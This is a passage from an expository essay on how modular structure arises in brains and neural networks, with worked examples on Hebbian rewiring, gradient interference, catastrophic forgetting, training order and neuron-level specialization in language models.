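A Hebbian rule could build modules through a feedback loop. Neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections, which makes them more likely to do so again. If each neuron can keep only a limited number of connections, connections among neurons that fire together gradually replace their connections to other neurons.

Damicelli, Hilgetag and colleagues (2019), in *Topological reinforcement as a principle of modularity emergence in brain networks*, tested a version of this loop that ignores activity and looks only at connections. They started with random networks of 100 nodes, each with 10 connections on average. For two unconnected nodes, they defined the overlap as

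overlap = (shared neighbors) / (neighbors of the less connected node + 1)

Two nodes that each have 10 neighbors and share 4 of them have an overlap of 4/11, or 0.36. A typical pair in such a random network shares about one neighbor. At each step, the rule connected a randomly chosen node to the node it overlapped with most among those it was not already connected to, then deleted another connection at random. Each new connection completes triangles, which raises the overlap of nearby pairs.

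The researchers ran this 500 times from each of 100 random starting networks, rewiring each connection about three times on average. The networks reliably became modular. The modules were partly predictable, because a random network contains groups with slightly more internal connections than average, and the rule amplified them.

In a second experiment, Damicelli and colleagues based the rule on the nodes' activity instead of their overlap. Each node was at rest, excited or recovering, and a resting node became excited if any neighbor was. The rule connected nodes that were often excited at the same time. This Hebbian version produced modules similar to those in the first experiment. But modules formed only when nodes with many shared neighbors also tended to be active together, and modularity appeared abruptly once that relationship was strong enough.

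These networks had no task, so their modules cannot be a response to task demands. In the earlier calculation, this raises the probability that brains would be modular even if task demands were not enough, though it is unclear by how much. The modularity was only structural, because the networks had no functions to specialize in. The rule also compares every unconnected node before choosing one, which takes more information than a single synapse has, and in long runs it tended to break the network into disconnected pieces. Damicelli and colleagues deliberately left out physical space. In a real brain, a preference for short connections and the developmental scaffold could supply much stronger starting groups than chance does, and a Hebbian rule might then sharpen them.

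As supporting evidence, Damicelli and colleagues cite recordings from real tissue in which two neurons were more likely to be connected the more neighbors they shared. The rule would produce this pattern, but short wiring would tend to produce it too.

### How tasks that share weights interfere

Backpropagation has no comparable loop that ties active neurons together. But it does link every pair of tasks that use the same weights. Let g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. One small step of gradient descent on A changes the weights by −ηg<sub>A</sub>, and the loss on B then changes by approximately

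ΔL<sub>B</sub> ≈ −η g<sub>A</sub>·g<sub>B</sub>

Suppose there are two weights, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the gradients are (1, 0.2) for task A and (−0.8, 0.6) for task B. Their dot product is 1 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.68, so a step that improves A raises B's loss by 0.068. The increase comes from the first weight, where the two gradients have opposite signs. If the tasks shared no weights, every term in the dot product would be zero and B's loss would not change.

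Training on both tasks at once makes the conflict less visible because both tasks still improve. The combined step lowers B's loss by 0.1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.032, whereas a step on B alone would lower it by 0.1, so interference removes about two-thirds of B's progress. Unlike the loop in Hebb's rule, which builds groups directly, interference only makes them advantageous.

Two tasks can share every weight without interfering with each other if they need changes in perpendicular directions. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each change both weights, but their dot product is zero. Pressure to reduce interference is a reason to expect some kind of separation, but it favors subspace modules as much as unit-level ones.

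Local rules have the same problem. *Perspectives in Memory Research* discusses early models of memory that stored associations using only information available at each synapse, and notes that related memories interfered with one another. The arithmetic is very similar. Suppose a simple Hebbian network stores two associations, from input p to output u and from input q to output v, with both inputs of length 1. Presenting p then produces

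u + (p·q) v

If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, so recalling u also retrieves 60% of v. Perpendicular inputs would remove this interference, which comes from storing several things in the same weights, regardless of the learning rule.

### Identifying objects and locating them

The primate visual system handles an object's identity and its location largely in separate pathways. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, asked whether this division makes learning easier. They used backpropagation to train small networks to identify which of nine shapes appeared in a 5 × 5 grid, and in which of nine positions. Some networks connected every hidden unit to both the "what" and "where" outputs, while others connected each hidden unit to only one of the two sets.

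Split networks did better only under some circumstances, mainly when both parts had enough units. A later summary in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990) made the stronger claim that a divided network learned much more efficiently with the right proportion of units in each part. The researchers made the division themselves, so the experiment shows that a suitable division can help gradient descent, but not that gradient descent would find it.

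Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto next tried to have learning make the division, in a design that is an ancestor of today's mixture-of-experts models. Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, tested a later version on the same two tasks. Several expert networks each produced an answer y<sub>i</sub>, and a gating network combined the answers using weights g<sub>i</sub> that summed to 1. Backpropagation trained all of them together, but the correction to expert i depended on how well it had done compared with the others. Its share was

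h<sub>i</sub> = g<sub>i</sub> exp(−e<sub>i</sub>/2σ²) / Σ<sub>j</sub> g<sub>j</sub> exp(−e<sub>j</sub>/2σ²)

where e<sub>i</sub> is its squared error and σ sets how strongly errors count. With σ = 1, equal gating weights, and squared errors of 1 and 3, the better expert's share is 73% and the other's is 27%. The better expert therefore learns more from that example, and the gating network shifts further toward it. This is a feedback loop like the Hebbian one, but it operates under backpropagation.

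The system had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. The "where" task in these images was simple enough for a network without hidden units. In every run, the expert with no hidden units learned "where" and one of the larger experts learned "what". In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, different experts learned to handle light, medium and heavy loads, and the system learned faster than a single network.

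These results show that backpropagation can produce functional specialization without any local learning rule. However, the design made specialization easy, because the network was already divided into experts that competed for examples, and the gating network received a signal identifying the task.

### When evolved networks divided

Bullinaria (2007), in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, used simulated evolution to remove some of that bias. Hidden units could connect to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. The number of each kind evolved, along with the learning rates and the range of the starting weights. Each network learned the 81 possible images by gradient descent, and the half of each generation that learned fastest became the parents of the next.

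The outcome depended on the error measure used in training. With squared error, evolution removed all the shared units and the networks became completely modular. With cross-entropy, which language models normally train on, every unit ended up serving both tasks, and these networks learned faster than the modular ones.

The difference comes from how the two measures correct a badly wrong answer. If the target is t and the output is o, the size of the correction is proportional to

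squared error: (t − o) × o(1 − o)
cross-entropy: t − o

If the right answer is 1 and the output is 0.01, the correction is proportional to 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.0098 with squared error. So when an update for one task pushes the other task's output far off, a network trained on squared error gets stuck. Using separate units for each task prevents this. A network trained on cross-entropy recovers quickly and can benefit from using all its units for both tasks. When Bullinaria allowed the error measure to evolve too, it became almost pure cross-entropy and the networks were again non-modular.

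Limiting connections changed the result. In networks with 72 hidden units, evolution removed units that served both tasks as the permitted fraction of connections fell, and almost none remained once it reached one half. That threshold partly reflects the setup, which has nine outputs for "what" and nine for "where". Full connectivity takes 72 × 18 = 1,296 connections, and a completely modular network takes exactly half of that. With more tasks, full separation would require a lower limit. Evolution met the limit by separating the tasks rather than deleting connections at random.

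Bullinaria then tried tasks in which networks classified points by two continuous measurements. With full connectivity, one pair of tasks favored shared units and another favored separate units. When networks had fewer than half of the possible connections, both pairs favored separate units. Brains connect far less than half of their possible pairs of neurons, so he concluded that limited connectivity gives brains a clear reason to be modular, whatever their exact learning rule.

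That conclusion may be too broad, since Bullinaria tested only gradient descent and a few small tasks. He acknowledged that real brains probably learn quite differently, and he found that the error measure affected learning speed more than the architecture did. But his results are closely relevant to ordinary transformers, where each MLP neuron can write to every coordinate of the residual stream and the usual loss is cross-entropy. With that combination, whether modules emerged in his experiments depended on the tasks. He also notes that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread work across the whole hidden layer, so training may not produce modules even where they would help.

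### A local rule with less interference

Brains might also use a learning rule that interferes less in the first place. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose prospective configuration, in which neurons first shift their activity toward what it should be after learning, and synapses then change to make the shift permanent. Their main example is a predictive coding network, in which extra neurons represent the difference between each neuron's activity and the value predicted for it. Each weight change uses only signals from neighboring neurons.

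Song and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of sound and keep its expectation of smell.

A tiny version of this network shows the difference. The sight of the river has activity 1 and feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds one output for sound and one for smell. All three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight into the sound output to 0.9. The sound output falls to 0.81, but the smell output, which was already correct, also falls, to 0.9.

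In the predictive coding version, the hidden neuron first settles at the activity h that minimizes

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The three terms are the mismatches at the hidden neuron, the sound output and the smell output. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that level the smell output would be too low, so its weight rises slightly while the other two weights fall. The outputs become about 0.92 for sound and 0.99 for smell. Both change less than under backpropagation, but the unwanted fall in smell is only 16% of the wanted fall in sound, compared with 53% under backpropagation.

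Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the actual and needed changes in the outputs. In this example, it is 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding. In their experiments, alignment under backpropagation fell as networks got deeper, but it stayed much higher under prospective configuration. They also alternated training between two sets of five clothing categories. With each method at its best learning rate, networks trained with prospective configuration forgot less of the task not being trained, and relearned faster, than those trained with backpropagation.

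Later work supports part of this and narrows it. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) finds that interference under backpropagation is worst in deep, narrow networks and depends on the starting weights. Large language models are deep but also very wide, so predictive coding's advantage may be smaller for them. In *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), the alignment between predictive coding's updates and backpropagation's stayed below 0.7 for every version, even those that learned better than the standard one. These rules are evidently not just approximations of backpropagation.

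Song and colleagues mainly study interference among weight changes while a network learns a single association. They think brains also need other mechanisms to protect old memories from new ones, a problem that becomes more serious when tasks arrive one after another. They don't measure modularity. But if brains do learn this way, interference would give them less reason to become modular than it gives networks trained by backpropagation.

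### Is a local rule necessary?

Modules do not seem to require a local learning rule. Clune and colleagues' networks evolved modules without learning during their lifetimes, and Achterberg and colleagues' networks became modular under backpropagation when long connections were penalized. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) compares gradient descent with four other rules, including Hebbian and predictive-coding variants, in small networks. All five learned the same patterns in the data at different speeds, so a network would need built-in modules for the same reasons under each rule. This comparison addresses when modules help, not whether a learning rule creates them.

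Interference pushes both local learning rules and backpropagation toward separation, but the push is fairly weak when connections are plentiful and errors are easy to correct. In Bullinaria's simulations, limited connectivity matters more than any difference between local rules and gradients. Hebbian learning may add a second route to structural modules that backpropagation lacks. Béna and Goodman still consider it an open question whether low-level, natural principles can produce both structural and functional modularity without researchers setting up the conditions.

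All of these comparisons use small networks. *SOLO* (2026) applies a form of local learning to language models with around a billion parameters, so that scale is now feasible. "Local" in machine learning often means that each layer has its own loss, which is a much looser restriction than confining the rule to one synapse. No published experiment seems to train two large transformers on the same data, one with backpropagation and one with a local rule, and compare their modularity scores and the effects of ablation. The experiment would also have to match the models' abilities, because a model that has learned less may look more or less modular for that reason alone.

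## Learning in sequence over a lifetime

Interference is a bigger problem when tasks arrive one after another. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* gives the example of bears and llamas, which can run and swim but not at the same time. While an animal learns to swim, it gets no practice at running, and it can't shuffle its past experiences the way a developer shuffles training data. Using separate parts of the brain for each skill would keep learning to swim from damaging the ability to run, so learning in sequence is another possible reason for brains to be modular.

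### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severely an artificial network can forget earlier learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They used backpropagation to teach a small network 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then 17 facts involving the number two. Within five rounds of training on the new facts, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% by round 10 and zero by round 15.

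People usually forget more slowly. In an earlier study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot abruptly.

French traces forgetting to overlap between the activity patterns a network uses for different inputs. Many early remedies reduced this overlap, for example with sparse codes. The networks then forgot less, but they were also worse at telling inputs apart and at generalizing. Generalization suffered because the same overlap lets a network apply what it knows to new cases.

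Forgetting can also be milder than it looks. A network that fails every question on old material can often relearn it quickly, so its weights must have kept some of the information. In highly structured domains, pretraining on a random sample of examples can eliminate catastrophic interference in later learning, because later examples resemble what the network already knows and require few damaging changes. Language is highly structured, so this result may apply to language models.

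Brains seem to protect well against forgetting, but not completely. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They were no faster at switching back to 40 than they had been at switching to 8, as if they had never learned it. Rats that learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports signs of catastrophic interference in people under some conditions but not others.

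### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain this with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reactivates it in the cortex, where each reactivation changes the synapses slightly. Old memories survive damage to the hippocampus because they depend on changes that have built up in the cortex.

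A simple calculation shows why one speed isn't enough. Suppose a memory m tracks a stream of experiences x by the rule

m ← m + η(x − m)

where η is the learning rate. An experience enters the memory with weight η, and after n more experiences its weight is η(1 − η)<sup>n</sup>. If η is 0.5, the experience starts with a weight of 0.5 but drops to about 0.0005 after ten more. If η is 0.001, the experience keeps 99% of its original weight over the same period, but that weight was only 0.001. The fast learner records the event and soon loses it, while the slow learner barely records it at all. Repeated reactivation lets the slow system accumulate a strong memory without large, disruptive changes.

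McClelland and colleagues argue that the cortex has to learn slowly, from a mix of old and new experiences, to discover the structure they share. The hippocampus makes this possible by supplying old experiences alongside new ones.

This is a good explanation of why a brain would have separate parts for fast and slow learning, but not of why the cortex would have one region for faces and another for words. Reactivation may even make that division less necessary, because it gives the cortex something closer to a language model's shuffled data than to events in their original order.

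### Evolving networks that remember two seasons

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested directly whether modularity reduces forgetting. They simulated organisms that had to learn which foods were safe. Each season had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the organism saw every food once a day. A year consisted of five days of summer followed by five days of winter, which had four different foods. A lifetime lasted three years, and the summer foods stayed the same each year. The researchers chose the poisonous foods at random for each lifetime, so organisms could not inherit knowledge of which foods were safe.

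Each organism had a small network with eight inputs for the foods, one for reward and one for punishment. Its connections changed during life by a modified Hebbian rule:

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η m<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

The new factor m<sub>j</sub> is a signal that modulatory neurons send to the receiving neuron j. When m<sub>j</sub> is zero, the connection doesn't change, so a network can switch learning on in one place and off in another. Chemical signals in brains do something similar, in a process called neuromodulation.

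Evolution set the wiring over 20,000 generations. In one condition, selection depended only on performance, and in the other it also favored networks with fewer connections. The researchers ran each condition 100 times. A perfect score was 1, and an organism that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
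| Runs with reward and food inputs in different modules | 4% | 31% |
| Median score | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Median score with memory erased after each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Median score without neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In a separate test, the networks spent 50 days in winter and then moved to summer. Those that had evolved with a connection cost remembered more about the winter foods and learned the summer foods better. They forgot a smaller share of what they had learned because they had learned more to begin with; the total number of associations they forgot was no lower.

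Networks that evolved without a connection cost did much better when their memory was erased between seasons, so most of their problem seems to have been that old learning got in the way of new learning. Networks that evolved with a connection cost did slightly better when they kept their memory, so memory had become useful to them.

It is less certain that modularity was responsible. The networks with a connection cost had fewer than half as many connections, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse wiring alone may reduce forgetting. The clearest module they identified separated reward signals from food signals, rather than summer from winter. Each season also had its own inputs, which made the seasons unusually easy to separate. Without neuromodulation, the connection cost still made networks more modular (a Q of 0.33 compared with 0.26) but hardly improved their scores. Modules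 seem to protect old skills only if the network can control where it learns.

Learning in sequence made modularity useful in this experiment, but evolution produced it because of the connection cost. Networks with and without that cost went through the same alternating seasons, and in both groups an organism that remembered old foods had an advantage. Yet the networks without the cost stayed less modular and performed worse. The strength of the cost also mattered. It normally influenced 75% of selection decisions, and when it influenced all of them, the networks did worse than those with no cost. Wentworth's objection that connection costs need careful balancing is therefore stronger here than in Clune and colleagues' earlier experiments.

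Tasks can also change over evolutionary time, and Wentworth prefers this explanation for modularity. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits toward a goal that changed every 20 generations. The goals shared subproblems but combined them differently. For example, a circuit given two pairs of inputs might have to report whether the inputs differed in both pairs and, under the next goal, whether they differed in at least one. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular, but those that evolved under changing goals had a part for each subproblem. No circuit had to keep an old skill while learning a new one, though, because selection rewarded only the current goal. Modules made these circuits easy to change, as in Clune and colleagues' retina task, whereas an animal that learns in sequence needs modules to keep its old skills unchanged. Ellefsen and colleagues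 also note that changing goals produce modules only at certain rates of change, and not in every kind of network.

### One task at a time or both together

Artificial networks usually learn several tasks best from shuffled examples, but people sometimes do better with one task at a time. For *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked about 200 adults to plant trees in two virtual gardens. Leafiness determined which trees grew well in one garden, and branch density did in the other. Participants had to work this out from the rewards. Everyone trained on 200 trees per garden, then took a test that mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

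Some participants finished all their training in one garden before starting on the other, which is called blocked training. Others had interleaved training, with the gardens in random order. The blocked group did better on the mixed test, by about half a standard deviation, although it had switched gardens only once during training. Its members were more likely to have learned two separate rules, while the interleaved group tended more toward a single compromise rule for both gardens that combined leaves and branches.

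An image-recognition network showed the opposite pattern. It quickly mastered both gardens under interleaved training, but under blocked training its accuracy dropped to chance after each switch.

The human result does not hold for every task. When Flesch and colleagues used rules based on mixtures of leaves and branches, which are hard to put into words, the groups did about equally well. The blocked group still kept the rules more separate but made more random errors. Other studies have found that interleaving helps people learn sports skills, translation and mathematics. But *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports an advantage for blocking when people learn to predict how two kinds of story unfold.

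Prior knowledge may explain some of the variation. People who already tended to sort the trees by leaves and branches benefited most from blocked training. Pretraining the network to reconstruct images of trees also reduced its forgetting but didn't eliminate it. This fits the earlier finding that experience with a structured domain protects what a network learns later.

The brain could handle separate rules in separate regions or through different activity in the same region. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) scanned people after they had learned a version of the tree task. In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, activity within each region mainly reflected the feature that mattered at the time, leaves in one context and branches in the other. The two features were represented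 along perpendicular directions.

These perpendicular directions are subspace modules within the same regions. The scans can't show whether different neurons carry the two rules. In recordings from individual neurons in two monkeys doing a similar task, one animal showed strong evidence of perpendicular codes, while the other's neural activity mostly followed a single feature. So the best human evidence of separation between tasks learned in sequence doesn't show that each task uses its own part of the brain.

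### Why shuffling can separate tasks

A small example shows why a network would separate tasks when it learns them together but not when it learns them one at a time. Suppose the network's answer to a certain input is a single weight w. Task A requires the answer 1 and task B requires −1, with losses of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)².

If the network learns A and then B, w ends up at −1. The loss on B is 0 and the loss on A is 4, but training no longer measures the loss on A and so does not reduce it. If the tasks are shuffled, the average loss is w² + 1. The best single value of w is 0, which leaves a loss of 1 on each task. Suppose the network has a second weight v, which it adds to its answer only when a cue for task A is present. With w = −1 and v = 2, it answers both tasks correctly. Gradient descent will find this solution on shuffled data, because using v lowers the average loss.

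*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) reports the same contrast in networks with hidden ReLU neurons. The networks judged a blob's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other, and an extra input indicated which task applied. After interleaved training, 20% of the hidden neurons were selective for one task. After blocked training, none were, and the networks treated the first task as if it were the second.

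The selective neurons work like gates. For example, a neuron might receive +2 from the cue for task A, −2 from the cue for task B, and between −1 and 1 from the image. During task A, its total input is between 1 and 3, so it responds to the image. During task B, the total is between −3 and −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Backpropagation then does not change the neuron's connections, because a silent ReLU neuron neither affects the output nor passes back an error.

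When Flesch and colleagues set these gates by hand, the network learned the tasks one after the other without forgetting. They then added a Hebbian update using Oja's rule after each step of gradient descent, and the network developed the gates itself under blocked training. Oja's rule finds the direction in which inputs vary most, which for these two tasks was the difference between the cues. Learning in sequence can therefore produce specialized neurons if a network also has a suitable local rule. However, the method needed a careful balance between the two kinds of learning, and the network forgot more as the blocks got longer. It is also unclear how well the method would work with hundreds of tasks and no clear cues.

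Shuffling tasks during training doesn't always lead a network to separate them either. In the 2022 study, Flesch and colleagues trained networks on interleaved tasks and varied the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights developed separate codes for the tasks. Those with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster, but they kept both features in both contexts and relied on the output weights to pick out the right answer. Both kinds solved the tasks, although the separate codes withstood noise better.

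*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* reports a similar result for transformers. As mice learned a task in virtual reality, their hippocampus came to represent identical surroundings differently depending on the situation. Transformers learned to predict the same sequences accurately but did not naturally develop such distinct representations. Accurate prediction requires representations to differ only in the directions that the output uses, so they can overlap in the others. Good performance on mixed data is therefore weak evidence of separate neurons.

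### The order of training in language models

Developers usually train large language models in a few stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a shuffled mixture of web pages, books, code and other text, so a single batch can include French poetry and tax law. Many developers then add mid-training, which uses a smaller, more selective mixture, often with more math, code or long documents. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

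The training stages form a sequence, so later ones could overwrite what the model learned earlier. But developers can mix the original data back into any later stage, which animals can't do. Deployed models also differ from animals because their weights normally stay fixed during use. They can keep new information in their context or in external notes without overwriting a skill. Updating the weights after every conversation would bring back much of the problem that animals face.

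Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, across seven training algorithms and ten models. They suggest that this is mainly because the training examples are close to what the model would already write. *Sparse but Critical* finds that reinforcement learning also substantially changes a model's predictions for only a small fraction of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that leaving most weights unchanged helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning.

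Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's changes to almost every weight matrix were nearly full-rank, which means that they affected almost all of the directions available to the matrix. This evidence doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning builds a small module for the new skill. Even a few scattered changes can be full-rank. For example, a 20 × 20 matrix with nonzero entries only on its diagonal is 95% zeros, but it can still change all 20 outputs.

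Which weights are trained may not matter much either. In *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov trained a random 1% of the parameters in three models, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This worked at least as well as training all of them. If a random 1% is enough, the location of the changes is weak evidence of where the skill is.

The number format also hides some changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the visible changes fall mostly on small weights, and that the bfloat16 number format strengthens this pattern. Bfloat16 stores only about eight significant binary digits, so rounding erases a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value. A change that is visible in a small weight can therefore disappear in a large one.

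### Forgetting and conflict as causes of separation

Shuffling greatly reduces forgetting, which may make language models less modular than animals that learn in sequence. But shuffling also makes conflicts between tasks part of the loss. For example, "Gift" means "poison" in German and "present" in English, so a model has to treat the same letters differently depending on the surrounding language. If it learned German first and English afterward, gradient descent could lower the loss by overwriting the German meaning. When both languages appear throughout training, the model has to keep both meanings.

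For networks trained by gradient descent, conflict between tasks is the better-supported cause of separation. Flesch and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they kept the tasks and architecture the same and changed only the order of training. But the effect varies. When Bullinaria's networks learned two tasks together using cross-entropy, they ended up using every hidden unit for both. Text also has so much shared structure that many of its "tasks" may help each other more than they conflict.

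Forgetting is a more plausible cause of modularity in brains, because natural selection can favor animals that keep their old skills even when each synapse's learning rule responds only to the present. But Ellefsen and colleagues' networks needed a penalty on connections to become modular, the tree experiments found separate directions of activity more clearly than separate locations, and the hippocampus and cortex divide learning mainly by speed. Learning in sequence therefore does little to explain why brains have regions for particular subjects, so its near absence from language models is only weak evidence that they will lack specialized parts.

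## Specialization in networks without the biological constraints

All five biological constraints could make brains more modular, but a network without any of them might still divide into specialized parts. Researchers can test this by training such networks and looking for parts that do different jobs. If they find such parts, they will have evidence for modular AI that doesn't come from brains.

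### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In 2019 a group of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks modeled on experiments with monkeys. The tasks included remembering a direction and judging which of two signals was stronger. The tasks came in random order, and any unit could connect to any other.

The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions of each task. In the network they examined most closely, the units fell into about 15 clusters, each involved in a different subset of tasks. The clusters corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks than to individual tasks.

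Two of the tasks presented two kinds of signal and required the network to decide using only one. One group of units took part mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Silencing the first group made the network fail the first task but left the others intact, and silencing the second group made it fail the second. This is a double dissociation in a network with no wiring costs or inherited layout, although its units, like neurons, could not have negative activity. These two groups were less separate in their wiring, because each excited itself but also had heavy inhibitory connections to the other.

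The researchers then trained 256 versions of the network, varying its design, its starting weights, its activation function, and penalties on its weights and activity. Networks that learned all 20 tasks had from 2 to 30 clusters. The activation function affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh that cuts off negative values, had only two clusters, the fewest the method could return.

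The penalties on weights and activity, the closest equivalents here to a connection cost and an energy budget, had less effect. The cut-off version of tanh also prevents negative activity but did not produce clusters, so nonnegative firing alone was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary recurrent networks with either kind of tanh never learned all the tasks, and the results for those functions come from a more complex design. The researchers could not explain why the activation function mattered so much.

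They also trained some networks on tasks in sequence, using a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. In these networks, more units took part in both of the tasks described above. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks showed the same mixing. Learning in sequence therefore made these networks less specialized and more like a brain, the opposite of what we would expect if sequential learning were a major cause of specialized neurons.

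### Separating faces from objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found similar separation in image-recognition networks. When they trained a network to recognize both faces and objects, it divided into one part for each, with weaker divisions for other visual categories. The early layers did general visual processing, and only the later ones had parts dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that she thinks brains have a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like."

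The experiment shows that a network can separate faces from objects without an inherited map or a shortage of energy. It is weaker evidence that separation is the best solution. Networks with 2 clusters and networks with 30 both learned the 20 tasks, so networks can perform well with different degrees of specialization. The AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained without any faces still developed a face-selective module, so that module cannot have been an adaptation to recognizing faces.

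### How to find the neurons behind an answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialization in six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a different network in the human brain. The language tasks tested grammar and word meaning. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical reasoning tasks included judging whether an object would float or sink, and the social reasoning tasks included judging how someone would feel after losing a competition.

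Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues kept a task for a given model only if the model answered both questions correctly in at least 60% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used attribution patching on pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" to find the MLP neurons that mattered most.

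1. Run the model on both versions and record the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer.
2. Compute the difference M between the model's scores for the two possible next words, "are" and "is".
3. Use backpropagation to find how much M would change if each neuron's activity rose slightly.
4. Multiply that slope by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two versions.
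5. Add up the results for all the pairs in the task, and keep the neurons with the highest totals.

The score for neuron i on one pair is

score<sub>i</sub> = (z<sub>i</sub> − z′<sub>i</sub>) ∂M/∂z<sub>i</sub>

where z<sub>i</sub> is its activity on the original version and z′<sub>i</sub> its activity on the alternative. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising its activity by 1 would raise M by 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but has no effect on the next word scores 0, and so does one that affects the next word but responds equally to both versions.

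The score estimates how M would change if the neuron's activity switched to its value on the other version. Making each switch separately would take more than a million runs of the model for every pair. The estimate assumes that M changes in proportion to the neuron's activity, which is only approximately true, so Han and colleagues checked the results with ablations.

### Specialization in six language models

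For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, set each one to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the question. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

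| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the clearest case. Altering the neurons for language barely affected reasoning, and altering the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered language accuracy by only 0.4 points. These results form a double dissociation. Social reasoning is the weakest case, because the difference between its last two columns is not statistically significant.

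The specialization was also visible in a model's writing. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how several days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. When they silenced a larger set of language neurons, the physics in the answer stayed correct but the grammar got worse. Silencing neurons for physical reasoning instead made the physics worse and left the grammar intact.

The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and later layers, though some language neurons were in the early layers. An analysis of whole layers would therefore have missed most of the separation.

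### Energy, interference and reuse

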